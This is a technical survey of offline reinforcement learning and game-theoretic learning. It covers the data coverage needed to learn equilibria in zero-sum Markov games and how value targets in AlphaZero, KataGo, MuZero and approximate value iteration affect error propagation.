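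DOSER uses a learned model of the environment to predict the state that follows each unfamiliar action the policy proposes. It treats the action as beneficial if that state looks familiar and has at least as high a value as the state that would follow the best action similar to the recorded ones. It then moves the beneficial action's Q-value toward the value of that similar action plus the difference in value between the two states. It moves the Q-values of all other unfamiliar actions toward the lowest value possible in the task.

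This method could help the newcomer from the first section by counting an unrecorded turn as beneficial if it leads back to a known street near the supermarket, but not if it leads into an unknown street. But predicting where the turn leads is itself extrapolation, because nobody has taken it. The comparison also leaves out the immediate reward, so it would miss an action whose benefit comes at once, such as b with its reward of 10. Wang and colleagues report better results than earlier methods, especially on data from mediocre policies. Their performance guarantee depends on how accurately the method models the environment and detects unfamiliar actions.

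Zhang and colleagues instead change which actions the training targets use. They shift each action a limited distance in a direction that raises a lower bound on its value. This bound is the mean of two Q-networks' estimates minus half the gap between them, which equals the smaller estimate. BCQ's weighted formula equals the mean minus a quarter of the gap, so it is a milder version of the same idea. The shift shrinks to zero during training because, they argue, a better policy needs less pessimism. The method improved two existing offline methods on D4RL.

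None of these methods is clearly best so far. Most of the evidence comes from simulated robots, and scores depend heavily on the dataset version and the settings. In one small maze, for example, CQL scored 84 in its original paper but 10.2 in the later comparison by Mao and colleagues. SCAS used the same settings for every dataset, while CQL's were tuned for each one. Not needing this tuning is an advantage for SCAS, because an offline learner cannot test different settings by acting.

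## What logged data must contain to learn equilibrium play

A single agent can learn a good policy offline from data that cover only that policy, because pessimism keeps it close to the recorded actions. Learning an equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game requires data that cover more than the states and pairs of actions that can occur when both players follow it, as Cui and Du (2022) proved in *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?*

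### Two games that fit the same data

In a matrix game, one player picks a row while the other picks a column, and the entry where they meet is the amount that the column player pays the row player. Here are two such games:

| | Game 1, column 1 | Game 1, column 2 | Game 2, column 1 | Game 2, column 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Row 2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose a dataset contains many rounds, but the players always chose either row 1 and column 1 or row 2 and column 2. All the recorded payoffs are 0, so the data fit both games equally well.

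In Game 1, the row player gets a higher payoff from row 1 than row 2 against either column, and the column player loses less with column 1 than column 2 against either row. The equilibrium is therefore row 1 against column 1. In Game 2, the same reasoning gives row 2 against column 2. Both equilibria have value 0, and the dataset covers both.

Even so, no learner can find a safe policy from these data, even with a million more rounds of the same kind. Let p be the probability that the row player picks row 1. An opponent who always picks column 1 wins an average of 1 − p per round in Game 1, and an opponent who always picks column 2 wins an average of p per round in Game 2. Either p or 1 − p is at least 1/2, so in one of the games the row player loses at least half a point per round to a best response, while the equilibrium policy would lose nothing.

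Pessimism about the missing payoffs gives the row player only the best compromise. If it knows that payoffs lie between −1 and 1, it can enter −1 for both missing ones. In the equilibrium of the resulting game, it picks each row half the time, which limits its loss to 1/2.

An agent acting alone could repeat a recorded choice and get the recorded payoff, but in this game the payoff of 0 for row 1 also depends on the opponent repeating column 1.

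The proof by Cui and Du hides even less. In their construction, the data include three of the four entries:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Row 2 | 0 or 1 (missing from the data) | 0.75 |

If the missing entry is 0, the equilibrium is row 1 against column 1, and the game is worth 0.25. If it is 1, the equilibrium is row 2 against column 2, and the game is worth 0.75. Cui and Du measure the quality of a pair of policies by its *duality gap*, which is the row player's exploitability plus the column player's. Every pair of policies has a gap of at least 0.25 in at least one of the two cases. Choosing each row and each column half the time gives exactly 0.25 in both.

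By the same measure, the gap in the example with two missing entries is at least 1. That example shows that data covering an equilibrium can be insufficient. Cui and Du's construction shows the stronger result that a single missing reply is enough to prevent learning.

Cui and Du note that their construction also works when the players take turns. Suppose the column player sees the chosen row before replying. If the missing entry is 0, row 1 guarantees 0.25 and row 2 guarantees 0, so a row player who picks row 1 with probability p falls short of the best result by 0.25(1 − p). If the missing entry is 1, row 1 guarantees 0.25 and row 2 guarantees 0.75, so the shortfall is 0.5p. For every p, at least one of these shortfalls is 1/6 or more.

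### Unilateral coverage

Cui and Du work with *Markov games*, which extend matrix games to several steps. In each state, both players choose an action, and the two actions together determine the reward and the probabilities of the next states. The row player has a policy μ and tries to maximise the total reward, while the column player has a policy ν and tries to minimise it. The pair (μ\*, ν\*) is an equilibrium.

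*Unilateral coverage* means that the data cover (μ\*, ν) for every ν and (μ, ν\*) for every μ, so they include everything that can happen when at least one player follows the equilibrium. They may leave out situations that arise only when both players depart from it.

The coefficient C\* measures how well the data meet this condition. Let d(μ, ν) be the probability that state s and actions a and b occur at step h when the players follow μ and ν, and let d(data) be the probability of the same event in the data. Then

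C\* = max { d(μ\*, ν) / d(data), d(μ, ν\*) / d(data) }

where the maximum is over all steps, states, pairs of actions and policies μ and ν. If the game has several equilibria, C\* uses the one that gives the lowest number. It is finite exactly when unilateral coverage holds for some equilibrium. A high C\* means that one player, by departing from the equilibrium, could often bring about a situation that rarely occurs in the data.

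For a matrix game, Zhang, Bai and Jiang (2023), in *Offline Learning in Markov Games with General Function Approximation*, draw the required entries as a cross centred on the equilibrium. In a game with five rows and five columns, it could look like this, with E as the equilibrium and x as the other required entries:

```
. . x . .
x x E x x
. . x . .
. . x . .
. . x . .
```

In a game with A rows and B columns, the cross contains A + B − 1 of the AB entries, or 19 of 100 in a ten-by-ten game. If the data are spread evenly over those 19 entries, C\* is 19, because a deviating player can make any one of them occur every time. If 98.2% of the data show the equilibrium itself and each of the other 18 entries makes up 0.1%, C\* is 1,000. When the equilibrium mixes several actions, the cross includes the row or column of each one. In rock-paper-scissors, both players mix all three actions, so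 the data must contain all nine entries.

The horizontal arm contains the results of the row player's equilibrium policy against every reply, and the vertical arm contains the same for the column player. Cui and Du's bound on the row player's exploitability uses only the horizontal arm. To become hard to exploit, a player therefore needs records of its own equilibrium policy against every opposing policy, including bad ones.

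This is a lot of data in a game with many turns. A game with ten alternating turns and ten legal moves at each turn can be played in ten billion ways. If the equilibrium always picks a single move and one player keeps to it, the other still has five free choices, which gives 100,000 games. The same is true with the players swapped, and the equilibrium game appears in both sets, so the cross contains 199,999 games. With twenty turns, it contains about twenty billion, far more than the 21 million games in AlphaZero's Go training, and a real game of Go is much longer.

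Unilateral coverage is sufficient because, when C\* is finite, an algorithm exists whose gap shrinks to zero as the data grow. It is necessary only in the worst case. If a condition on the data allows even one deviation to be missing, every algorithm fails on some game that meets the condition. Some datasets are enough to identify an equilibrium without covering the cross. For example, if payoffs cannot exceed 1 and the data show that row 1 yields 1 against every column, the row player cannot do better than row 1, whatever the other rows yield.

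The condition is also hard to check. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization*, object that it is circular, because C\* depends on an equilibrium the learner does not yet know. They instead tie coverage to a reference policy known in advance.

### A pessimistic estimate for each player

In a zero-sum game, a low value is bad for the row player but good for the column player, so a single estimate cannot be pessimistic for both. Cui and Du's algorithm, Pessimistic Nash Value Iteration, therefore keeps two estimates, one pessimistic for each player.

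It works backwards from the last step, H, to the first. For every state s and pair of actions (a, b), it counts the records n(s, a, b) at that step and uses them to estimate the reward and the probabilities of the next states. With rewards between 0 and 1, the two estimates are

Q_low = estimated reward + average of V_low over next states − b(n)

Q_high = estimated reward + average of V_high over next states + b(n)

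In the simplest version, b(n) = 4H√(ι/n), where ι is a logarithmic term and n is set to 1 if there are no records. The algorithm also keeps Q_low from falling below 0 and Q_high from rising above the largest reward still available. In each state, it then solves two matrix games, one using Q_low and one using Q_high. The values of these games become the V_low and V_high used for the step before. The algorithm outputs the row player's policy from the low game and the column player's policy from the high game.

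Coverage fails in the construction with one missing entry, and the algorithm fills that entry with a pessimistic guess for each player. With plenty of data on the other three entries, their corrections are close to zero. The missing entry becomes 0 in the low game, so the row player picks row 1, and it becomes 1 in the high game, so the column player picks column 2. If the true entry is 0, the row player's choice is right, but the column player is exploitable by 0.5, because row 2 wins 0.75 against column 2 in a game worth 0.25. If the true entry is 1, the column player's choice is right, but the row player is exploitable by 0.5.

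With unilateral coverage, the proof for the row player has three steps:

1. With high probability, V_low is no higher than what the row player's new policy really guarantees against a best response.
2. The new policy's exploitability is at most twice the sum of the corrections b(n) that would accumulate, on average, if the equilibrium policy μ\* played against the opponent from the low game.
3. One side of that imagined contest follows the equilibrium, so the data cover it, and the corrections shrink as the records accumulate.

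The third step explains why the learner does not need data on its own new policy, which nobody can know in advance. A refined version of the algorithm, which uses the variance of the next states' values to make smaller corrections, has this guarantee:

duality gap ≤ Õ( √(C\* · S · A · B · H³ / n) )

- **C\*** is the coverage coefficient.
- **S** is the number of states.
- **A** and **B** are the numbers of actions available to the row player and the column player.
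- **H** is the number of steps in an episode.
- **n** is the number of recorded episodes, which must be at least C\*SABH⁴ for the bound to apply.
- **Õ** means that the formula leaves out constants and logarithmic factors.

Because of the square root, halving the gap takes four times as much data. With 100 states, ten actions per player, ten steps and C\* = 100, the formula gives a gap of 0.1 out of a possible 10 after about 100 billion episodes.

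### Removing the product of the action counts

The product AB counts every pair of actions, although the cross in a matrix game with a single-move equilibrium contains only A + B − 1. Yan, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Offline Zero-Sum Markov Games*, replaced the product with a sum. They study endless games with a discount factor γ, where 1/(1 − γ) plays the role of H. To reach a gap of order ε, their algorithm needs about

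C_clipped · S · (A + B) / ((1 − γ)³ ε²)

recorded steps, again leaving out logarithmic factors. They also prove that no algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case.

The algorithm is simpler than the refined version by Cui and Du. Both keep a pessimistic estimate for each player, but this one uses all the data at once instead of splitting them into parts. The improvement comes mainly from a sharper analysis of how errors in the estimated transitions depend on errors in the estimated values.

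C_clipped has the same form as C\*, but it caps each probability in the numerator at 1/(S(A + B)), so it is never larger than C\*. In the ten-by-ten matrix game with data spread evenly over the cross, C\* is 19 and C_clipped is 19/20. If we leave out the horizon, C\*AB is 1,900, while C_clipped · (A + B) is 19, the number of entries in the cross.

For turn-based games, Cui and Du prove that their refined algorithm has a gap of at most Õ(√(C\*SH³/n)), which matches the best possible result for a single agent. The action counts drop out of the bound because a turn-based game always has an equilibrium in which each player picks a single action in each state, whereas simultaneous choices may require players to randomize. Go is turn-based, but the bound still grows with the number of states, and Go has 10¹⁷² of them, so the bound has no practical meaning for a learner that treats every position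 separately.

### When less than the full cross is enough

Zhang, Bai and Jiang replace the table with a general class of functions, such as those a given neural network can represent. For each pair of policies, their method keeps every function in the class that roughly satisfies the Bellman equation on the data. The highest and lowest values among these functions are the optimistic and pessimistic estimates for that pair.

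For each player, the method subtracts the pessimistic value of a candidate equilibrium from the optimistic value of that player's best deviation. The difference is an upper limit on what the player could gain by deviating. The method outputs the candidate with the smallest worst-case gain.

A position missing from the data can therefore count as covered if all the functions that fit the data assign it the same value. But the guarantee requires the function class to contain nearly correct value functions and to satisfy, at least approximately, the completeness condition on Bellman updates. The method also compares all the candidate policies, so it is impractical for training a large network and is mainly useful for showing what the data can determine.

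Zhang and colleagues also show that the full cross is sometimes unnecessary. Once a deviation is clearly bad, the learner does not need to know exactly how bad it is. In this example, the equilibrium is row 1 against column 1:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Row 2 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Row 3 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the equilibrium makes up 90% of the data, each of the four deviations in the cross makes up 0.1%, and the target gap is 0.01. A bound based on C\* requires accurate estimates of all the deviations, which takes about ten million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms. But about 1,000 rounds are enough to show that the deviations are worse than the equilibrium. After that, only the equilibrium entry has to be accurate, which takes about 11,000 rounds.

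This saving depends on having at least some data on each deviation, or on a function class that rules the deviation out. If a reply never occurs in the data and nothing else limits its value, its optimistic estimate stays at the maximum. Zhang and colleagues' result therefore helps when replies are rare, but does not contradict the impossibility result for missing replies.

### Regularised games and practical methods

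Recent work tries to avoid explicit pessimism by changing the game. In a *KL-regularised* game, each player has a fixed reference policy and pays a penalty for departing from it. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, divided by a constant η. A best response then gives each action a probability proportional to

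(reference probability) · exp(η · expected payoff)

so a lower η keeps the players closer to the reference.

Zhang, Chen and Jiang (2026), in *Beyond Pessimism*, study single-step games. Their method estimates the payoffs by least squares, then solves the regularised game with those estimates and no pessimistic correction. They prove that its gap shrinks in proportion to 1/n rather than 1/√n, so reducing the gap tenfold takes about ten times as much data instead of a hundred times.

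The proof has two parts. First, errors in the estimated payoffs shift the equilibrium by at most 2η times the largest average error along the cross, because errors elsewhere cancel in a zero-sum game. Second, the penalty makes the loss grow with the square of the shift, so a shift of 0.01 produces a loss on the order of 0.0001. The squared payoff error shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so the gap does too.

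This method still requires unilateral coverage. In the example with two missing entries, suppose the reference policies pick each action half the time and the fitted payoffs for the missing entries are 0. The regularised equilibrium is then the reference, which loses 1/2 per round to an unrestricted best response in either game.

The guarantee also covers only opponents subject to the same penalty. If a move with a reference probability of 0.001 turns a certain loss into a certain win, raising the payoff from −1 to +1, a real opponent could play it every time. With η = 1, the best response under the penalty plays it in only about 0.7% of games, and it never plays a move whose reference probability is zero.

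*Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to games with many steps and also proves a rate of 1/n. However, its theorem requires a condition equivalent to 4H²(η + log(1/α)) ≤ 1, where α is the smallest positive probability in the reference policies. If a reference policy ever mixes two actions, α is at most 1/2 and log(1/α) is at least 0.69, so the condition fails even for H = 1. As stated, the theorem therefore covers only reference policies that always pick a single action, and regularisation then forces the players to follow those policies.

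*Pessimistic Minimax Learning for Public-Private Information Games under Unilateral Coverage* (2026) extends unilateral coverage to games in which each player has some private information. *Rank Without an Oracle* (2026) applies the same idea to choosing between models of a game's payoffs. It compares the models on the policies that players would use and on those that result when one player switches to a different policy.

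Nguyen and Wellman (2026) observe in *Conservative Equilibrium Discovery in Offline Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* that no dataset for a large game covers a policy and all the deviations from it, so a learner usually cannot even verify that a proposed solution is an equilibrium. They therefore look for policies that appear close to equilibrium and for which the possible replies are relatively well known.

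The method trains several neural networks to predict how the game responds to each action, and measures uncertainty by how much the networks disagree about rewards. It then builds up a set of policies inside this learned model of the game by repeatedly training a new policy against a mixture of the existing ones. Each new policy is trained on the predicted reward minus a penalty for uncertainty. In some training episodes, the opponent instead acts at random and the policy is trained only to keep uncertainty low. This favours policies that lead to well-understood situations even when the opponent does something unusual.

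Nguyen and Wellman tested the method on a bargaining game with at most ten turns, using datasets of 500 to 2,000 games. The policies it found tended to leave players less to gain by deviating than those found by earlier offline methods. Bargaining is not zero-sum, though, and the method relies on disagreement between networks, which can be low even when all of them are wrong.

### Staying near the data when an opponent chooses too

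A player who repeats only recorded moves can still leave the data, because the opponent's reply may not be recorded. The player can favor moves to which most replies are recorded, as Nguyen and Wellman's method does, but cannot stop the opponent from choosing an unrecorded one.

Stronger pessimism can leave the learner with no basis for choosing between moves. Suppose that every legal move in a turn-based game allows at least one reply that is missing from the data, and that the learner treats each missing reply as a loss for itself. The opponent sees each move before replying and can always pick a missing reply, so the learner counts every move as lost. To rank the moves, it has to generalise from the replies it has seen.

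Records of expert play may not cover how to act in every state. *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* (Freihaut, Viano and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three states, in which a learner imitates experts who play an equilibrium, without seeing any rewards. From the starting state, player 2 chooses between a quiet state with no rewards and a contest that favours player 1. At equilibrium, player 2 always avoids the contest, so the records contain no examples of how player 1 should play it.

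Suppose each player in the contest picks heads or tails, and player 1 wins 3 points from player 2 if the choices match and loses 1 point to player 2 if they differ. An expert player 1 who picks each side half the time wins an average of 1 point, so player 2 would be making a mistake by entering the contest. But a learner that has never seen the contest might always pick heads. Player 2 can then enter, pick tails and win a point every time.

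Freihaut and colleagues prove that a fixed set of expert records cannot solve this problem in general, however large it is, even if it includes every state that a best response to the expert's policy would reach. The dangerous deviations are the ones that would lose to the expert, much as Go adversaries can play weakly by ordinary standards and still beat the engine they target. Unilateral coverage would include these deviations because it requires the data to cover μ\* against every ν, including poor ones.

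The problem becomes solvable if the learner can ask the expert what to do in new states. Freihaut and colleagues' algorithm fixes one player to the expert's policy, learns how the other player can reach each state, and then collects and imitates the expert's choices there. In a two-player race on a three-by-three grid, plain imitation of the equilibrium records stayed exploitable as the records grew, while this algorithm became steadily less exploitable as it made more queries to the expert.

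As an AlphaZero-style engine improves, its self-play games increasingly resemble the expert records, with strong moves answered by strong moves. If a bad plan is rare in these games, good answers to it are rare too. The first training games contain many bad moves, but the replies are also bad, and a buffer that keeps only recent positions eventually discards those games. Once training stops, the engine's weights are fixed, and an opponent can search for positions it plays badly without giving it any new training data.

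Unlike a fixed dataset, self-play data changes as the engine's policy changes. If the engine finds a deviation that beats its current policy, it starts to play it, and later training games include the deviation and the replies to it. This corrects weaknesses that the engine can find by itself. It is much less effective against a plan that requires many consecutive moves the engine rates as bad, because the engine rarely plays such a sequence. Self-play also gathers data around the current policy, whereas C\* measures coverage around an equilibrium.

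The impossibility results also assume that the learner can learn a missing payoff only from data. In the two matrix games, a player who knew the rules could fill in the missing entries and would need no records. A Go engine has the rules built in, so it can search the positions that follow an unusual reply even if no training game included that reply. But unless the search reaches the end of the game, it relies on the value head's estimates for unfamiliar positions.

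## Whether value heads trained on game outcomes share the bootstrapping failure

An AlphaZero-style value head learns from the results of finished games. These results don't include value estimates of other positions, so errors cannot spread through them as they do through bootstrapped targets. The head can still be wrong about positions missing from its games, and its errors can affect the training data indirectly, because the engine uses the head to choose the moves that lead to the results.

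### Why errors do not spread through game results

In the earlier example with actions a and b, the state before s had a bootstrapped target of 4.5 but an outcome target of 0.9. A board game shows the same contrast. Suppose the player to move in position P can go to A or B. Every training game that reached P continued to A, and the player won 60% of them. B is a lost position that never occurred in training, but the value head rates it at 0.98 for this player.

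| Target for P | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrapped, one step | max(0.2, 0.98) | 0.98 |
| Average game result | 0.6 · 1 + 0.4 · (−1) | 0.2 |

With bootstrapping, the error would spread to earlier positions. If the opponent's only move in the previous position leads to P, the earlier position gets a target of −0.98 once the network has learned the value for P.

Using game results as targets also prevents values from diverging. In the earlier model with a single weight w, bootstrapping multiplied w by 1.4 at every update. If the target is instead the recorded outcome, 0, each update halves w. After ten updates, the estimates for the recorded and unseen pairs are about 0.001 and 0.002 instead of 28.9 and 57.9. The unseen pair's estimate improves only because the two pairs share a weight and both true values are 0. If the unseen pair had its own weight, its estimate would stay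 at 2.

Training on game outcomes also does not correct the value of 0.98 for B. The copied Atari agents in Ostrovski and colleagues' experiments collapsed for this reason even when they were trained on outcomes.

An engine that runs 800 simulations per move can make up to 160,000 evaluations in a 200-move game, but it trains only on the 200 positions that occur in the game. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (Trudeau and Bowling, 2023) argues that this limits AlphaZero, because its search needs accurate values for the positions in its tree. The paper also notes that AlphaZero picks moves at random only near the start of a game, so later positions are less varied, and that each game supplies one noisy result for all its positions.

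One remedy, Go-Exploit, starts many training games from an archive of positions that occurred in earlier games or in the search. In Connect Four and 9-by-9 Go, it learned more than standard AlphaZero from the same amount of training. This supports the view that coverage matters, but starting partway through also made the games shorter and so produced more independent results, which would help even without better coverage.

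### How search lets value errors into the training data

The policy head's training target comes from the search, which depends on the value head. In position P, the search soon favors B because the value head gives it an estimate of 0.98, so the policy head learns to recommend B. The value head's error at a position missing from the data has then entered the policy head's training target.

Later games reach B and end in losses, which correct the error. An underestimate lasts longer because the search gives the move few visits and the policy head learns to assign it a low probability. Underestimates also last longer in other learners that collect their own data.

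According to KataGo's documentation of its training methods, if the search consistently undervalues a tactic, the whole window of recent training data can fill with games that reinforce the mistake, until the policy head gives the correct move a probability near zero. The documentation shows three positions in which an older network gave the correct move probabilities of 0.008%, 0.03% and 0.11%.

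AlphaZero's random noise is meant to help the search try moves that the policy head overlooks. It takes a quarter of the total probability and, roughly speaking, spreads it over about eleven random moves, so any particular move on an empty 19-by-19 board has about a 3% chance of receiving this boost. KataGo directs half of the noise toward moves that the policy head rates above most others, because overlooked moves usually still rank above the obviously bad ones. Its developers consider the evidence for this method only suggestive.

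KataGo also slightly flattens the policy head's probabilities before each search. It repeats a position more often in the training data if the search result differed sharply from the policy head's prediction, but this helps only once the search has found the overlooked move.

KataGo's developers have also added training positions by hand. The project's *Extra Networks* page offers a network for 9-by-9 boards that they trained further on a varied set of positions, including large trees of positions that the main networks had evaluated badly. The page recommends it only for that board size, because the extra training made it lose its ability to evaluate other sizes.

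Resignation also lets value estimates influence the results. In the chess run described earlier, the engine could resign in 80% of its games once its expected score fell to 5%. Suppose it wrongly rates a won position below that threshold, but would win every time if it played on. The average result from that position is 0.8 · (−1) + 0.2 · 1 = −0.6, or an expected score of 20%. The next network would then stop resigning there.

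But if the engine handled the position so badly that it won only a tenth of the games it played on instead of resigning, the average would be −0.96, or an expected score of 2%, and the engine would keep resigning a won position. KataGo avoids this by playing every training game to the end, but it searches less and records fewer training samples once one side is clearly losing.

### What KataGo and MuZero train on

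Some engines also train on values from the search. This brings bootstrapping back, since the search averages the network's own estimates.

| Training method | Value target |
|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Result of the game |
| MuZero on chess, Go and shogi | Result of the game |
| MuZero Reanalyze | Value from a new search of an old position |
| KataGo, main value head | Result of the game, with a small exception |
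| KataGo, short-term value heads | Average of search values from the following turns |

MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero, searches with a learned model of the game instead of its rules. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) keeps AlphaZero's squared-error loss for values in the three board games. Trudeau and Bowling describe a variant, MuZero Reanalyze, that searches old positions again with the latest network and trains on the resulting values. These new targets benefit from what the network has learned since, but they also contain its current errors.

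KataGo's main value head predicts the result of the game. Unlike AlphaZero's, it treats a win and a loss as two classes and uses a cross-entropy loss, so it avoids the slow learning from confident mistakes that squared error causes. Three additional heads predict weighted averages of the search values at the current turn and later ones:

target(t) = (1 − λ) · Σ λ^k · search value at turn t + k

The sum runs over k = 0, 1, 2 and so on. The three values of λ correspond to average horizons of about 6, 16 and 50 turns on a full-sized board. With λ = 5/6, the current search value has one sixth of the total weight, and turns six or more ahead have about a third.

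These targets are less noisy than a game result. KataGo's developers find that adding them usually makes training slightly faster and the main head's predictions slightly better, although they have not fully retested this with recent networks. The additional heads share layers with the main head, so a mistaken search value can influence the main prediction through those layers even though the main head is never trained to predict it.

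KataGo's main value head was trained on game results, with one exception. In 2.5% of positions in its original training run, KataGo tried an alternative move, searched the position that followed, and used the winning chance from that search instead of a game result. These positions gave the network some data on how to refute moves it would not normally play, but only when the search found the refutation.

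Since 2021, KataGo's network has also predicted its own error, which AlphaZero's does not. It estimates the squared difference between its short-term value and the search values of the next few turns, and the search gives less weight to positions where this estimate is high. But those search values come from a search that uses the same network. If the search repeats the network's mistake for the next several turns, the recorded error is close to zero, and the network learns to predict a low error for that position.

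### When both players make the same mistake

If both copies of an engine overlook the same refutation, the game result confirms their mistake.

Suppose an attacker can always win by capturing a large group, but the attacking copy finds the capture in only a fraction q of the games. The average result for the defender is

(1 − q) · 1 + q · (−1) = 1 − 2q

With q = 0.02, the average is 0.96, so a perfectly trained value head gives the defender a 98% chance of winning. The estimate stays above 50% as long as the attacker misses the capture in more than half of the games. More games of the same kind would make the estimate more precise but would not correct it.

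A bootstrapped target can do better here if it considers every legal move. Suppose the capture is available immediately and the network correctly rates the resulting position as won for the attacker. The maximum over all legal moves then gives the attacker a target of 1, even if no training game included the capture. Further updates can carry this value back to earlier positions in the data, through the same maximum that spreads overestimates.

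This fails if the network also assigns the wrong value to the position after the refutation. A capture that takes thirty moves to prepare is harder to learn than one that takes a single move, because the correct value has to pass through many positions that may also be missing from the training data.

So far, this is an argument about what could happen. Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, provide indirect evidence from two games with exact solvers, Connect Four and Chomp. In Chomp, players take turns removing a square from a grid together with all the squares below and to the right of it, and whoever takes the top-left square loses. Kong, Ram and Yu trained AlphaZero three times for each board and compared its moves with the solver's in 60 self-play games.

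In Chomp, a move is correct if it leaves the opponent in a lost position. The first player always starts in a won position, but AlphaZero's first move was incorrect in every game on both rectangular boards.

| Game | Correct moves, standard AlphaZero | Correct moves, with solver's advice |
|---|---|---|
| Chomp, 9 by 10 | 61% | 95% |
| Chomp, 10 by 11 | 47% | 100% |
| Connect Four | 79% | 85% |

The players often failed to exploit each other's mistakes, so the results of these games were unreliable labels for the positions in them. A player could lose a winning position, regain it, and then win or lose the game depending on who made the last mistake.

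For the last column, Kong and colleagues also trained the policy head to prefer the solver's best moves, but left the search, self-play procedure and value targets unchanged. The large improvement in Chomp shows that the network could represent much better play, and suggests that self-play had not provided the necessary information.

The study did not measure the value head's errors, so it does not show directly that training on wrong results gave the head wrong values. Longer training might also have led to more correct moves. In Connect Four, the solver gives faster wins higher scores, so some of the moves counted as mistakes may only have delayed a win. On square Chomp boards, where the winning strategy is simple, AlphaZero found a correct move on every winning turn of the games that Kong and colleagues examined.

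### Earlier experiments with value targets

Programs learned game values by bootstrapping long before AlphaZero. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer, 2026) mentions a 2009 chess program that reached master level by learning from the values of its own minimax search.

*A0C* (Moerland et al., 2018) adapts AlphaZero to tasks with continuous actions, such as swinging up a pendulum. It trains the value network on the highest action value found by the search instead of the final outcome, mainly because outcomes are noisy. It does not use the average value over all visits, because in a small search many visits go to exploratory moves.

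In 2020, Willemsen, Baier and Kaisers, in *Value targets in off-policy AlphaZero*, compared the game result with three targets taken from the search:

- **Soft-Z** is the search's average value for the current position.
- **A0C** is its average value for the position after the most visited move.
- **A0GB** follows the most visited moves to the end of the search tree and uses the network's value there.

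They object to training on game results mainly because training games include exploratory moves, so an engine that plays its best moves in competition has learned values for a weaker player. They tested this in a corridor where the agent can leave at any step, for a reward of 0 or −1 depending on the side, or continue to the end for a reward of 0.1.

Continuing is always best, but exploration lowers its average result. If the end is eight steps away and the agent accidentally takes each side exit 5% of the time at every step, it reaches the end in 43% of attempts and its average result is about −0.24. An agent that learns from these results will prefer to leave immediately for a result of 0.

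Willemsen and colleagues used a table of values and ran 40,000 episodes with each target. The agent reached state 7, near the end of the corridor, only 14 times with outcome targets, compared with 43 times for soft-Z, 106 for A0C and 540 for A0GB. Only A0GB led to the best action in every state. Outcome targets therefore created a gap in the data without any bootstrapping. Low average results made the agent less likely to go further, so it collected few records of the later states.

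In Connect Four and a small version of the board game Breakthrough, all three search-based targets led to faster learning and stronger play than game results, with little difference among the three. However, Willemsen and colleagues note that training on game results avoids the combination of bootstrapping, off-policy learning and function approximation that can make values diverge, because game results measure the policy that produced the data.

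### Bootstrapped targets on solved games

Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer tested whether this danger appears in practice. Their method, approximate value iteration (AVI), has no policy head and no tree search. For each position s, it evaluates the position s′ after every legal move and uses the target

y(s) = max [reward − γV(s′)]

The minus sign is there because V(s′) is the value for the opponent, who moves next. The program then usually plays the move with the highest value, but sometimes a random one.

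Boige and colleagues compared AVI with their own version of AlphaZero on Connect Four and 7-by-7 Hex, in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. The two methods used the same basic network, the same number of training positions and 2.4 million updates each. AlphaZero ran with 32, 64, 128, 256 or 512 simulations per move. For each game, they trained AVI with 20 random seeds and AlphaZero with 5 at each simulation count.

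The main test sets contained 1,500 Connect Four positions and 445 Hex positions, all from random play. Exact solvers provided the correct values. For each position, Boige and colleagues measured the value error, which is the absolute difference between the network's value and the correct one, and the *regret*, which is how much worse the chosen move was than the best move.

AVI did not diverge in any of its 20 runs on either game. Its value error was lower than that of every version of AlphaZero, and the gap widened during training. More simulations improved AlphaZero's values, but even 512 did not close the gap.

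AVI had a smaller advantage in choosing moves. In Connect Four, its regret was close to that of the best AlphaZero versions, and in Hex it was lower than any of theirs. In direct matches, scored 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, AVI averaged −0.09 against the 512-simulation AlphaZero in Connect Four and +0.38 in Hex, where it won about 69% of the games. It needed at most 7 network evaluations per move in Connect Four and 49 in Hex.

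Boige and colleagues then found that AVI's lower value error was also useful in play. To separate the value function from the way of choosing moves, they kept AlphaZero's search and policy head but replaced its values with AVI's. The combined program made fewer mistakes against the Connect Four and Hex solvers at every amount of search tested. AVI's values also worked better in a Connect Four program that looked several moves ahead without a policy head.

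They also generated artificial games with known values and no board, so the network could not rely on visual patterns. AVI had lower value errors than AlphaZero in deep and narrow games, shallow and wide games, and balanced games. Its advantage in choosing moves was smaller in the deep and narrow games, where search could compensate for AlphaZero's less accurate values.

For Othello and 9-by-9 Go, Boige and colleagues had no exact solver. AVI again trained stably, over five seeds per game, but its one-step player lost to MiniZero, an existing AlphaZero-style program that used 200 simulations per move. Using AVI's values in MiniZero's search made MiniZero stronger in both games.

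### Why bootstrapping remained stable

Boige and colleagues suggest that alternating turns may stop errors from accumulating. In a task with a single decision-maker, an overestimate remains an overestimate as it passes to earlier states. In a two-player game, a value that is too high for one player is too low for the other, so the error changes sign at every turn.

This effect could be large. In the earlier endless task with γ = 0.9, the average overestimate settled just under 14. If two players take turns and both have ten equally good moves, the average error B instead satisfies

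B = 0.9 · (1.54 − B)

which gives about 0.73. The protection is weaker if only one player has a real choice. If the other player's replies are all forced, the sign changes twice between one choice and the next, and B rises to about 7.3.

Boige and colleagues present this explanation as a hypothesis, and other features of the experiment may also have helped keep training stable. The games ended after at most 42 or 49 moves, so every position was fairly close to a true result. AVI kept collecting new games, so it could visit and correct overrated positions. The networks for Connect Four and Hex used layer normalisation, which prevented divergence in Yue and colleagues' experiments. However, these networks' value outputs were unbounded, so a saturating output cannot explain the stability.

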